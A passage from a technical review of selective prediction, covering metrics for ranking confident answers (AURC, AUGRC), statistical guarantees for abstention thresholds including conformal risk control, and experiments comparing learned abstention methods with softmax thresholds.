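which is about 0.048 for the CIFAR-100 network.

Even after the subtraction, E-AURC depends on accuracy. A random order gives a constant selective risk of r, so its AURC is r and its E-AURC is −(1 − r)·ln(1 − r). That is 0.09 for a classifier with 10% errors and 0.31 for one with 40% errors, although both rankings are random. Traub and colleagues cite two earlier papers that reached the same conclusion. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from their mass spectra, instead reports AURC relative to a random order.

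Papers also calculate the area under the curve in different ways, so their values may not be directly comparable. The Pap smear study joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, from 1/n to 1. This gives the first point less weight than it has in Geifman's average. The difference is usually small with thousands of cases.

Traub and colleagues' more serious objection is to how AURC weights errors. An error at position t in the ranking adds 1/t to the selective risk at that point, 1/(t + 1) at the next, and so on to 1/n. With 1,000 test cases, an error on the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error at position 500. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses the weight of an error as −ln(1 − G(s)), where G(s) is the share of cases with a lower score than s. The weight is 0.69 in the middle of the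 ranking and 4.6 at the 99th percentile, and grows without limit as G(s) approaches 1.

Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under the curve of the unconditional error rate, which they call generalized risk. An error at position t counts equally at every threshold that lets it through, so its weight falls in a straight line from the top of the ranking to the bottom. An error on the most confident of 1,000 answers counts twice as much as one at position 500. For right-or-wrong answers, with accuracy a, Traub and colleagues show that

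AUGRC = (1 − AUROC)·a·(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

The first term grows with the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer that are ranked in the wrong order, and the second is the area for a perfect ranking. AUGRC therefore always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. AURC doesn't always improve in these cases.

### When the two areas disagree

Suppose two systems each answer ten questions and get four wrong. If we rank each system's answers from most to least confident, system A's errors are at positions 3, 6, 8 and 10, and system B's are at positions 1, 8, 9 and 10.

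| | System A | System B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.75 | B |
| AURC | 0.251 | 0.358 | A |
| E-AURC | 0.138 | 0.245 | A |
| AUGRC | 0.17 | 0.16 | B |
| Selective risk at 20% coverage | 0% | 50% | A |
| Selective risk at 70% coverage | 29% | 14% | B |

System B has the lower selective risk at 60%, 70% and 80% coverage. System A has the lower risk only at 10% and 20%, and the two are equal at all other levels. A has the better AURC because B's single confident mistake gives it a selective risk of 100% at 10% coverage. B is the better choice if the system will answer most questions. A would be better for a designer who wanted only the one or two safest answers, though ten questions are far too few to decide that.

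Such a disagreement between equally accurate systems can arise only if their curves cross. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* proves that, for two equally accurate models, one has the better coverage–risk curve throughout if and only if it has the better ROC curve throughout. In that case, AURC, AUGRC and AUROC all rank the two models in the same order.

To test how often the choice of area matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, which contain house numbers, wild animals, tissue slides and everyday objects. When they averaged results over 500 resamplings of each test set, the top three scores changed on five of the six datasets if AUGRC replaced AURC. But on the original test sets, the same score, or the same group of tied scores, came first under both measures on all six datasets. The choice of area seems to matter more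 for judging whether a new method beats its close competitors than for finding a good one.

In one comparison on the CIFAR-10 photographs, a method called Deep Gamblers, which trains the network to output a measure of its own uncertainty, had better accuracy and AUROC than a rival based on repeated noisy runs of a network, but a worse AURC. The four most confident of its 446 errors produced the first four peaks in its curve, up to about 27% coverage. For both methods, the most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or had wrong labels. AURC may therefore penalise a method for mistakes in the test set, and an evaluator who finds a spike at low coverage should first check the labels of the images that caused it.

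### Risk at a fixed coverage

A deployed system runs at one threshold, so an average over every coverage includes many settings nobody would choose. The alternative is to report selective risk at a coverage users might accept, such as 80%, or to report the highest coverage that keeps risk below a target. *When should we trust the annotation?* reports coverage at several target risks and checks on separate data that the system meets them. Traub and colleagues accept such single-point measures for describing a particular application, but think they are misleading for comparing methods in general, because a method can be best at 70% coverage and poor at 90%. They suggest computing the area under only part of the curve if a user can rule out the other coverages.

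*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) reports both AURC and selective risk at 80% coverage for six language models on biomedical questions from PubMedQA. A separate program compares each claim with the evidence and supplies the confidence score. Llama 3.3 70B had a lower AURC than DeepSeek's chat model (0.429 against 0.444) but a higher selective risk at 80% coverage (61.9% against 59.0%).

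The fixed points also show a problem that can't be seen from the areas. All six models had a higher selective risk at 80% coverage than when they answered every question, though some of the smaller increases could be due to chance. For GPT-4o mini, the risk rose from 51.5% to 56.0% because the least confident fifth of its answers were wrong only about a third of the time. Its AURC of 0.411 is well below its overall error rate, which suggests a useful score, but the benefit comes entirely from lower coverage. Abdaljalil and colleagues conclude that abstention reduces risk sharply at moderate coverage, but their results don't support this for a user who needs 80% of the questions answered.

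The measured risk is less certain at lower coverage because fewer answers remain. If a system answers k test cases with a true selective risk R, the standard error of the measured risk is about √(R(1 − R)/k). For a set of 1,000 cases and a true risk of 5%, this is 0.8 percentage points at 80% coverage and 2.2 points at 10%. At 1% coverage only ten answers remain, and a single error moves the measured risk by ten points. A system with a true risk of 20% at that coverage would still answer all ten correctly about one time in nine. The measured risk is therefore least reliable at the left end of the curve, where selective prediction looks most impressive and AURC gives errors their greatest weight.

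## What a finite sample can guarantee about a threshold

A coverage–risk curve estimates the risk at each threshold from a limited number of test cases. A designer who wants to promise that at most 1% of future answers will be wrong has to allow for the chance that the test cases produced unusually few errors. El-Yaniv and Wiener begin with the strongest promise, that a selective classifier never makes an error.

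### Answering only where every candidate agrees

In the noise-free setting, the learner chooses from a fixed set of candidate rules, one of which labels every case correctly. The learner discards every rule that gets a training case wrong. For a new case, it answers if the remaining rules all agree on the label and abstains otherwise. The learner never discards the correct rule, so a unanimous label is always right.

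Suppose a metal rod passes inspection if it is shorter than some unknown cut-off. In the training data, the longest rod that passed measured 40 mm and the shortest that failed measured 47 mm. The cut-off must lie between these lengths, so the system answers for rods that are at most 40 mm or at least 47 mm long, and abstains in between. No other strategy that rules out errors completely can answer more cases, because any rod in between would pass under some possible cut-offs and fail under others.

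Coverage depends on how quickly the training cases eliminate rules. Suppose the remaining rules disagree on more than a share ε of future cases. Then all m training cases must have missed this region of disagreement, because a case inside it would have eliminated at least one of them. The probability of that is at most (1 − ε)^m. With N candidate rules, there are at most 2^N possible sets of remaining rules. Adding up the probabilities shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

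coverage ≥ 1 − [N·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)] / m.

For 100 rules and 95% confidence, this guarantees 92.8% coverage with 1,000 training cases and 99.3% with 10,000. For 1,000 rules and 1,000 training cases, it guarantees only 30%.

The formula is useless for an infinite set of rules, such as linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no general coverage guarantee exists for linear classifiers. In their counterexample, the cases of each class lie on an arc, and the two arcs bulge towards each other. A new point on one arc lies slightly outside the straight segment between its nearest training points. A line through this gap can put the new point in the wrong class, another line can put it in the right class, and both fit all the training data. The system therefore abstains on every new case, however many training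 cases it has seen.

The arcs are a deliberately bad example. If the cases come from a finite mixture of normal distributions, linear classifiers do have a coverage guarantee that improves with more data. Noise is probably a bigger obstacle in practice. When two classes overlap, no rule labels every case correctly, and one unlucky training case can eliminate the best rule. A more realistic guarantee would allow some errors and a small chance that the guarantee fails.

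### Certifying a target risk

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, make this kind of promise for a network that somebody has already trained. The designer chooses a target selective risk and a failure probability δ, then uses labelled cases to find a threshold. If the system answers k of these cases and makes e errors, the upper bound b on its true selective risk solves

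Σ C(k, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(k − j) = δ, with j running from 0 to e.

C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of k. The left-hand side is the probability of seeing e errors or fewer if the true risk is b. If the true risk were higher, so few errors would be even less likely.

With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^k = δ. To certify a risk of at most 1% at 95% confidence, the designer needs 0.99^k ≤ 0.05, which first holds at k = 299. Each error raises the required k.

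| Errors among the answered cases | Answered cases needed for 1% risk at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

These numbers refer only to answered cases, so a system with 50% coverage needs about 600 labelled cases to reach 299. They are also valid only if the designer fixed the threshold in advance. A system with a true risk of 0.5%, half the permitted level, passes the 299-case test, which permits no errors, only 22% of the time. With 2,000 answered cases, the test permits 12 errors, and the same system passes about four times in five.

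To find the threshold, Geifman and El-Yaniv sort the labelled cases by confidence and repeatedly halve the range in which the threshold may lie. If the bound is below the target, the search tries a lower threshold. Otherwise it tries a higher one. The bound at any step could fail by chance, so the procedure divides δ by the number of steps. With 5,000 cases there are 13 steps, and the number of error-free cases required rises from 299 to 554.

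They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10 photographs, using about 5,000 images to choose the threshold, 5,000 to check it, and a δ of 0.001. With a target risk of 1%, the system answered on 79% of the images used for checking and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. The measured risk also stayed below the reported bound for the other five targets.

However, the reported bound of 0.99% does not seem to follow from the formula. The chosen threshold gave about 31 errors in 3,900 answers on the first set. At 99.9% confidence, that implies a bound of about 1.3% for a single fixed threshold, and about 1.5% after the correction for 13 steps. The experiment shows that the threshold worked well on new images, but it does not guarantee an error rate of at most 1% at that confidence.

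### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, gives a guarantee for a set of possible answers instead of a single answer. The designer defines a score for how badly a label fits an input, such as one minus the probability the model gives that label. The designer then scores the correct label for each of n calibration cases, which are labelled cases kept out of training.

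The method assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of these cases is equally likely. The score of the next case's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. With 99 calibration cases, it has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest calibration score. If the system outputs every label with a score up to that value, the resulting set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. Researchers in conformal prediction call this percentage "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of cases a system answers.

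A designer could let the system answer when the set contains a single label and abstain otherwise. Some robots use a similar rule to decide when to ask a person for help. But the 90% guarantee applies to all cases together, not just to the cases the system answers. If 60 of 100 sets contain one label and all ten misses are among them, one in six of the system's answers is wrong.

### Controlling the unconditional error rate

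Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from missed labels to any loss that has a known maximum and never increases as the system becomes more cautious. The unconditional error rate qualifies, because withholding an answer never creates an error. The designer chooses the lowest threshold at which

(e + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where e is the number of calibration cases that the system answers wrongly and α is the permitted error rate. With 999 calibration cases and an α of 5%, the system may make 49 errors.

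The added 1 in the numerator counts the next case as an error. To see why this works, suppose someone who knew the next case's outcome chose the lowest threshold at which the error rate over all n + 1 cases was at most α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss would be at most α. The designer assumes the worst about the next case and so chooses a threshold at least as high. A higher threshold cannot increase the loss, so the expected loss is still at most α.

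*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that this expectation is an average over both the calibration data and the next case. A designer has only one calibration set, and the true error rate it leads to may be above the target. With 999 cases and 49 errors, the true error rate typically differs from 5% by about 0.7 percentage points, and it is above 5% for nearly half of possible calibration sets. The binomial bound limits the share of sets that exceed the target to δ, which is partly why it needs more data. Conformal risk control can permit a 1% unconditional error rate after 99 calibration cases with no errors, while the high-probability guarantee on selective risk needs 299 answered cases.

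### Why selective risk needs a different method

Selective risk, unlike the unconditional error rate, can rise with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows why by assigning a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer and α to an abstention. Selective risk is at most α exactly when the average loss is at most α. These are Chow's costs with c = α, although the aim here is to keep the average loss at or below α, not to minimise it. Raising the threshold past a wrong answer reduces its loss from 1 to α, but raising it past a right answer increases its loss from 0 to α.

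The argument for conformal risk control then fails at its last step, because a stricter threshold may have a higher loss. A jagged curve can dip below the target by chance, and a search for the lowest acceptable threshold tends to find such dips. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter, the method's expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the maximum. They suggest replacing each loss with the highest value it takes at any stricter threshold. This restores the guarantee, but for selective risk it gives every right answer the same loss as an abstention, so the system never answers.

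*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by separately testing each threshold in a list of candidates. For each one, it calculates how likely the calibration results would be if the threshold's risk were above α, and certifies the threshold if that probability is small enough. For right-or-wrong answers, the designer can use the same binomial probability as before.

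Testing many thresholds makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance, so the simplest version divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds and a δ of 5%, certifying 1% risk takes 757 answered cases without an error. A second version starts with the threshold most likely to be safe, uses the full δ for each test, and stops at the first failure. This brings the requirement back to 299, but the designer has to choose the order without looking at the calibration data. If the system answers fewer than 299 cases at the first threshold, that threshold fails even with no errors, and the procedure certifies nothing. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the certified thresholds are safe, so the designer can pick the one with the highest coverage without a further correction.

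Angelopoulos's 2026 paper gives a weaker guarantee, which limits selective risk on average instead of with high probability. The average risk can exceed the target by an amount that depends on how far the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. This amount is small if the error rate crosses the target sharply, and larger if the error rate stays close to the target over a long stretch of the ranking. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a related guarantee for a fixed list of thresholds, if the calibration sample is large relative to the list.

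Angelopoulos ran an experiment on ImageNet photographs with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90% on the answered cases, and estimated a slack of 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was slightly below 90% with ordinary conformal risk control and slightly above it with the version corrected for the slack. *Learn then Test* was much more conservative, and its results varied more. The corrected version looks like a good choice if average risk is what matters, but Angelopoulos estimates the slack by resampling the calibration data and has no proof yet that this estimate is reliable.

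### Guarantees for accepted cases and for groups

*Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) combines abstention with conformal sets. The system first accepts enough cases to meet a coverage target, then outputs a set of labels for each accepted case. If the acceptance threshold is calculated only from the calibration cases, it treats them differently from the next case, so the accepted cases are no longer exchangeable. SCRC-T recalculates the threshold with each new input included, which restores exchangeability and bounds the average risk on accepted cases. SCRC-I calculates the threshold once and uses a cautious estimate of coverage. It limits the unconditional loss to α times that estimate. The loss on accepted cases is the unconditional loss divided by the true coverage, so it is at most α if the true coverage is at least as high as the estimate.

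Both versions met their targets on CIFAR-10 and on retinal photographs graded for diabetic eye disease. With a coverage target of 70% and a risk target of 10%, SCRC-I had an average risk of about 9.6% on CIFAR-10 and 9.3% on the retinal photographs. But its sets contained about 2.5 labels on average, which is half of the five severity grades for the retinal photographs, so the guarantee is much weaker than one about a single diagnosis. Xu and colleagues claim that SCRC-I's guarantee holds with high probability over calibration samples. Their proof limits the loss only on average over those samples, so the claim seems stronger than the proof supports.

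A guarantee for all cases together can also hide a high error rate in one group. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) sets a threshold for each group in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then each subject, then each difficulty level. A question goes to the most specific group whose threshold it passes. The method divides δ among the groups so that the guarantee covers all of them at once. If five separate groups split a δ of 5% equally, certifying a risk of at most 1% takes 459 answered cases with no errors in each group, or 2,295 in total.

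Salem and colleagues tested three small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a risk limit of 10% and a δ of 5%. For Qwen3-4B, the hierarchy reduced the share of random splits whose measured risk exceeded the limit from 11% to zero in 500 trials. It also reduced coverage from 85% to 48% and selective risk from 7.0% to 1.8%, far below the limit. The paper does not compare the method with a single threshold at the same coverage, so answering fewer questions may account for much of the improvement.

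The 11% for a single threshold already exceeds the permitted 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set, but two other causes are likely. The measured risk on the test half fluctuates around the true risk, and the method picks the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tried. The hierarchy sets its thresholds the same way, so its formal guarantee may need that correction too.

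| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement strategy | Selective risk, to zero | With certainty, if one candidate rule is perfect |
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Selective risk | With high probability over calibration samples |
| Conformal prediction | Chance that the set misses the correct label | On average over calibration samples and cases |
| Conformal risk control | Unconditional error rate | On average over calibration samples and cases |
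| *Learn then Test* | Selective risk at every certified threshold | With high probability over calibration samples |
| SCRC-T | Loss of the label sets on accepted cases | On average over calibration samples and accepted cases |
| Salem and colleagues | Selective risk in every listed group | With high probability, subject to the doubt about correction |

### When future cases differ

These guarantees all assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) adds that the model must stay fixed and that exchangeability must hold given the data used to train it. Training cases therefore usually cannot be used for calibration, because the model may do better on them than on new cases.

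Salem and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then testing on a set in which half were hard. A single threshold exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B. Separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels never exceeded it for these two models. "Hard" meant that the model had low confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect, but the single threshold still exceeded the limit in 31% and 36% of trials when another model's confidence defined difficulty. Separate thresholds help when the mix of known groups changes, but they can't protect against a group that wasn't identified in advance.

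After a larger change, every method that learns only from old data can fail. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods for predicting a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. On new cases like the old ones, the conformal methods' ranges contained the true value at least 94.6% of the time on each of seven datasets. On much less familiar cases, such as concrete older than any tested specimen, the average rate fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave a range.

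The twelfth method gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones, and abstains when too few do. It abstained on 85% of the unfamiliar cases on average. On most of the rest, close to 95% of its ranges contained the true value, but for old concrete, only 67% of the few ranges it gave contained the true strength. Weighting also cannot detect a change in the relation between input and answer if the inputs look the same.

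Even a new prompt can invalidate a language model's threshold. When Salem and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, its selective risk rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating with examples from the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, at 36% coverage. Recalibration also needs a minimum amount of data. Certifying even a 10% risk at 95% confidence requires at least 29 answered cases with no errors. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B to ARC from another benchmark, calibrating on 25 ARC questions gave zero coverage. Coverage was 28% with 50 questions and 70% with 500.

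## Experiments on classifiers: learned abstention against a plain threshold

The guarantees above hold for any confidence score, but a poor score leads to low coverage. A neural network's softmax response requires no extra computation, since the network already calculates it with every prediction. But ordinary networks are trained to answer every case. Several research groups have instead trained networks to abstain, either by changing the training loss or by adding an abstention head, an extra output that determines whether the network answers. Both methods add complexity, so they are worthwhile only if they outperform a threshold on an ordinary network's softmax response.

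### Putting the cost of abstaining into the loss

The most direct approach is to train the model to minimise Chow's loss, which is 1 for an error and c for an abstention. Standard training methods can't do this, because a small change to the model's parameters usually changes no decisions and so leaves the total loss the same. The designer needs a substitute loss that changes gradually with the parameters and reaches its minimum at the same decisions.

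Bartlett and Wegkamp proposed such a loss for two classes in 2008. The model outputs a single number, which is positive for the plus class, negative for the minus class and close to zero for an abstention. Let z be this number for a plus case, and the number with its sign reversed for a minus case, so that z is positive when the model is right. The loss is

- 1 − z·(1 − c)/c if z is below 0,
- 1 − z if z is between 0 and 1,
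- 0 if z is above 1.

With c = 0.1, the loss rises nine times as fast on the wrong side of zero as it falls on the right side. Suppose an input belongs to the plus class with probability q. Moving the output from 0 towards +1 then lowers the expected loss by q per unit through the plus cases and raises it by (1 − q)(1 − c)/c per unit through the minus cases. The move reduces the expected loss overall only if q is above 1 − c, which is Chow's threshold. If neither class reaches that probability, the best output is 0.

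This model still uses one function both to classify and to abstain. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, credit Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri (2016) with being the first to train a predictor and a separate selection function together. A separate function helps when the classifier is too simple for the task. Suppose a classifier always answers "plus" above some cut-off, but half of the cases far above the cut-off are minus. Its confidence grows with distance from the cut-off, so it is most confident where half its answers are wrong. A separate selection function can exclude that region.

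### SelectiveNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv motivate their method with an exam that has ten questions, one on each topic of a course. Students must answer any five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who spreads the same effort over all ten. Similarly, a network that will answer only 70% of cases could devote its capacity to those cases.

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head classifies the image. The selection head gives a number g between 0 and 1, and the system answers if g is high enough. The auxiliary head classifies every image during training, and the designer discards it afterwards. If R is the selective risk, φ the coverage and φ* the target coverage, the training loss is

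½ · [R + 32 · max(0, φ* − φ)²] + ½ · (average loss of the auxiliary head).

R and φ use the fractional values of g, so an image with g = 0.5 counts as half answered. R also replaces the error rate with a loss that changes gradually. Without the second term in the brackets, the network could lower its selective risk by answering only a few easy images. This term adds a penalty that grows as coverage falls further below the target. For a target of 70%, the penalty is 0.08 at 65% coverage and 0.32 at 60%. The auxiliary head keeps the network from settling on a subset of the training images before it has learned useful features, and then overfitting to that subset.

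Coverage on new images can differ from the target. With a target of 75%, SelectiveNet answered 80% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs. The softmax response missed the target by more, answering only 64% when Geifman and El-Yaniv set its threshold on the training images, presumably because a network is more confident about images it has trained on. Setting the threshold on fresh images solves both problems, and these images don't need labels because coverage does not depend on which answers are right.

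Geifman and El-Yaniv also tested whether a network has to be trained for the coverage at which it will run. They trained five networks for coverages from 70% to 90%, then adjusted each network's threshold to test it at all five levels. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79% and the one trained for 80% had 0.86%, a difference within the noise. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51% and the one trained for 70% had 0.32%. Training for the operating coverage therefore seems to matter only when the alternative is a network trained for a very different coverage, which gives the exam analogy limited support.

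### Deep Gamblers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, treat classification as a horse race. A gambler divides one unit of money among m horses, one for each class, and a reserve. If the true class is y, the stake on it pays o times its value, the other stakes are lost, and the reserve keeps its value. The network outputs these m + 1 shares, and training maximises the average of

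log(o · b_y + b₀),

where b_y is the stake on the true class and b₀ is the reserve. The designer picks the payoff o between 1 and m. Below 1, betting never pays, and above m, spreading the money over all the horses always beats the reserve. After training, the system abstains when the reserve exceeds a threshold, which the designer can move without retraining.

If the class probabilities are known, calculus gives the best division of the money. The gambler reserves everything if no class has a probability above 1/o. If only the top class, with probability p, is worth a bet, the gambler stakes (o·p − 1)/(o − 1) of the money. With o = 2.2, the value Liu and colleagues chose for CIFAR-10, and the remaining probability shared equally among the other nine classes, the gambler reserves 73% of the money at p = 0.6 and 18% at p = 0.9. A threshold on the reserve selects the same cases here as a threshold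 on p.

The two scores differ when two classes are both likely. If an image is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the gambler can put half the money on each and receive 1.1 whichever is right, so the best reserve is zero. Ranking by the reserve would therefore put this image, which has a 50% chance of error, ahead of the one with p = 0.9. Trained networks don't have to match this ideal gambler, but the calculation gives no reason to expect the reserve to be a better score than the top probability. Liu and colleagues themselves argue that the core of the method is the internal representation the network learns from this loss, not the reserve.

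The loss can also be hard to train with. On CIFAR-10, networks with a payoff below 6.3 learned to abstain on everything, unless Liu and colleagues first trained them with the ordinary loss for 100 passes through the data.

### The original gains

The table gives the selective risk on CIFAR-10 for the same type of network, VGG-16.

| Coverage | Softmax response | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers |
|---|---|---|---|
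| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% |
| 95% | 4.55% | 4.16% | 3.49% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% |

At 80% coverage, each system answers 8,000 of the 10,000 test images. About 84 of those answers are wrong with the softmax response, 69 with SelectiveNet and 53 with Deep Gamblers. The SelectiveNet paper reports its largest relative gain on photographs of cats and dogs, where the error rate at 80% coverage fell from 0.68% to 0.35%, or by about 13 errors in 4,000 answers. On house numbers at 95% coverage, SelectiveNet and the softmax response performed about equally well.

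Liu and colleagues copied the figures for the other methods from the SelectiveNet paper. Their network, Deep Gamblers, was already more accurate at full coverage, so part of its lead doesn't come from abstaining. Dividing each system's risk by its risk at full coverage roughly corrects for this. At 80% coverage, risk falls to 15% of its full-coverage value for the softmax response, 13% for SelectiveNet and 11% for Deep Gamblers. At 70% coverage, Deep Gamblers has the highest ratio of the three. Its error margins come from networks with neighbouring payoffs instead of repeated runs, so they may not reflect how much the results vary by chance.

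Learned selection has a clearer advantage when the model predicts a number, because there are no class probabilities to threshold. In predicting the strength of concrete samples, SelectiveNet had a mean squared error of 30.5 at 80% coverage. The error was 35.5 for an ordinary network run 200 times with random parts switched off, using the spread of its predictions as the score.

### Keeping the network and replacing the score

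Each of these methods changes both the classifier and the score that ranks its answers, so comparing the complete system with an ordinary network does not show which change helped. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to separate the two effects, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2023. The designer trains the network with the method's special loss but ranks its answers by the softmax response instead of the method's own selection score.

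*Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026) repeats this test for SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers and also finds that both do better with the softmax response. The abstention heads therefore don't seem to explain the original gains. The special losses may instead have produced better classifiers, as Liu and colleagues suspected. The test is less conclusive for Deep Gamblers because its classes and its reserve share the same total probability, so a large reserve also lowers the top class probability unless the designer rescales the classes to add up to 1.

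The 2026 paper's own method uses the softmax response to guide the selection head during training. On ImageNet data, but not on CIFAR-100, this head alone did much better than SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers did with the softmax response, so a learned score may still be worth training on larger datasets. But this comparison again changes both the network and the score, so some of the gain could come from a better classifier.

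### A broader benchmark

Pugnana and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared at most seven methods on at most ten datasets, mostly of images. They tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables. The goal for every method was the lowest selective risk at a fixed coverage, and the thresholds were set on separate calibration data. Besides selective risk, they checked whether each method kept to its target coverage, whether it abstained mostly on one class, and how it handled inputs from outside the training distribution.

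The 18 methods fall into three families. The first adds an "abstain" class, as Deep Gamblers does. This family also includes self-adaptive training, which gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels. If the network's predictions keep differing from an image's label, that label loses weight and the loss pushes the network to abstain on the image. The second family trains a selection head, as SelectiveNet does. The third takes a score from a trained classifier, such as the softmax response, the average softmax response of several networks, or a second network's estimate of the probability the first one gave to the true class.

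No method was clearly best. Most differences were not statistically significant, and the best choice depended on which criterion mattered most. A test that compares 18 methods can miss small differences, so the methods may not be equally good, but a large and general advantage for learned abstention would probably have shown up across 44 datasets. For a designer who already has a trained classifier, the softmax response is a sensible default, and a more complex method should replace it only if it performs better on the designer's own data.

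### Where the remaining gap comes from

If neither family of methods has a clear advantage, the next question is what keeps all of them from ranking perfectly. With a perfect ranking, a classifier with accuracy a has a selective accuracy of 100% up to coverage a and a/φ at any higher coverage φ. Rabanser and Papernot call the shortfall from this ideal the selective classification gap and trace it to five sources:

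- **Noise:** the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the answered cases.
- **Model limits:** how much less often the actual classifier is right on those cases than the best possible one.
- **Ranking error:** the accuracy lost because the system does not answer the cases on which its classifier is most likely to be right.
- **Sampling:** chance variation in a finite test set.
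- **Training and shift:** imperfect optimisation, and differences between the training data and later cases.

The two bell curves used for Chow's rule show the effect of noise alone. The system in that example uses the true probabilities, so no other system using the same measurement can rank the cases better. At 47.9% coverage, its selective risk is still 3.7%, whereas a perfect ranking would give zero, and the whole gap comes from the overlap between the classes.

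Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of these terms, which they call an error budget. The sum can exceed the gap, so the terms can't be read as shares of it. At full coverage the gap is always zero, because every ranking answers the same cases, yet the noise term for the bell curves is 15.9%. The terms also overlap, since noise and model limits together already equal the selective risk, which the gap can't exceed. A bad ranking does harm by filling the answered set with cases where these two terms are large.

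Their formula for model limits also differs from the description above. It compares the classifier's chance of being right with the probability of class 1, so it gives zero for a classifier that always answers "1", however often that is wrong, and the stated bound can then fail. The bound holds if the term measures the shortfall from the best possible classifier, as their text says it does.

The experiments vary one suspected cause at a time. To test the effect of noise, Rabanser and Papernot pushed two interlocking crescents of points further into each other. They also tested a network on photographs that human annotators had labeled differently. More noise or disagreement lowered selective accuracy. The photographs give weaker evidence than the crescents, because an image that people disagree about may also be hard for a network for other reasons.

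To test the effect of model limits, Rabanser and Papernot compared small, medium and large networks on CIFAR-100 and on photographs of car models. The larger networks came closer to a perfect ranking. They acknowledge that a larger network often improves both the answers and the ranking, so this experiment can't separate the two.

To study ranking error, they compared four scores on each of three networks, again on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration over the plain softmax response but barely changed the gap, because it mostly keeps the order of the scores. Self-adaptive training reduced the gap slightly. Ensembles, which average the predictions of five separately trained networks, reduced it the most.

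An ensemble can reorder cases because it adds information that a single network doesn't have. Suppose one network in an ensemble of five labels two images, each with a confidence of 0.90. The other four networks also give the first image's label 0.90, but they give the second image's label only 0.50. The averages are then 0.90 and 0.58. Rescaling the first network's scores could not have separated the two images, because it gave both the same score. The improvement requires training and running five networks, which may cost more than sending a few extra cases to a person.

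Some forms of recalibration can make abstention worse. Histogram binning, for example, replaces all scores within a range with a single value. If 70% of a network's scores fall in a single bin from 0.9 to 1, no threshold can give a coverage between zero and 70% unless the system chooses at random among the tied cases.

Rabanser and Papernot also describe a test for remaining ranking error. The designer trains a second model to predict whether the first will be right on each input. If the second model predicts errors better than the first one's confidence does, the ranking can still improve. If it doesn't, the remaining gap is more likely to come from noise or the classifier itself, though a weak second model could fail to predict errors that a better one would.

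To test the effect of shift, they distorted the crescents, corrupted the CIFAR-10 photographs, and ran a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital outside its training data. The gap grew as the shifts became more severe. A network trained to abstain could in principle recognise unfamiliar inputs better than the softmax response. Liu and colleagues report one encouraging example, with two overlapping clusters of points in training and a third, distant cluster only in testing. Deep Gamblers rejected the third cluster much earlier than an ordinary network whose inputs were ranked by how evenly it spread its probabilities. But the ideal boundary between the two training classes runs through the third cluster, so a good classifier should be uncertain there anyway. A cluster far to one side of the boundary would be a harder test.

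### Groups that abstention can harm

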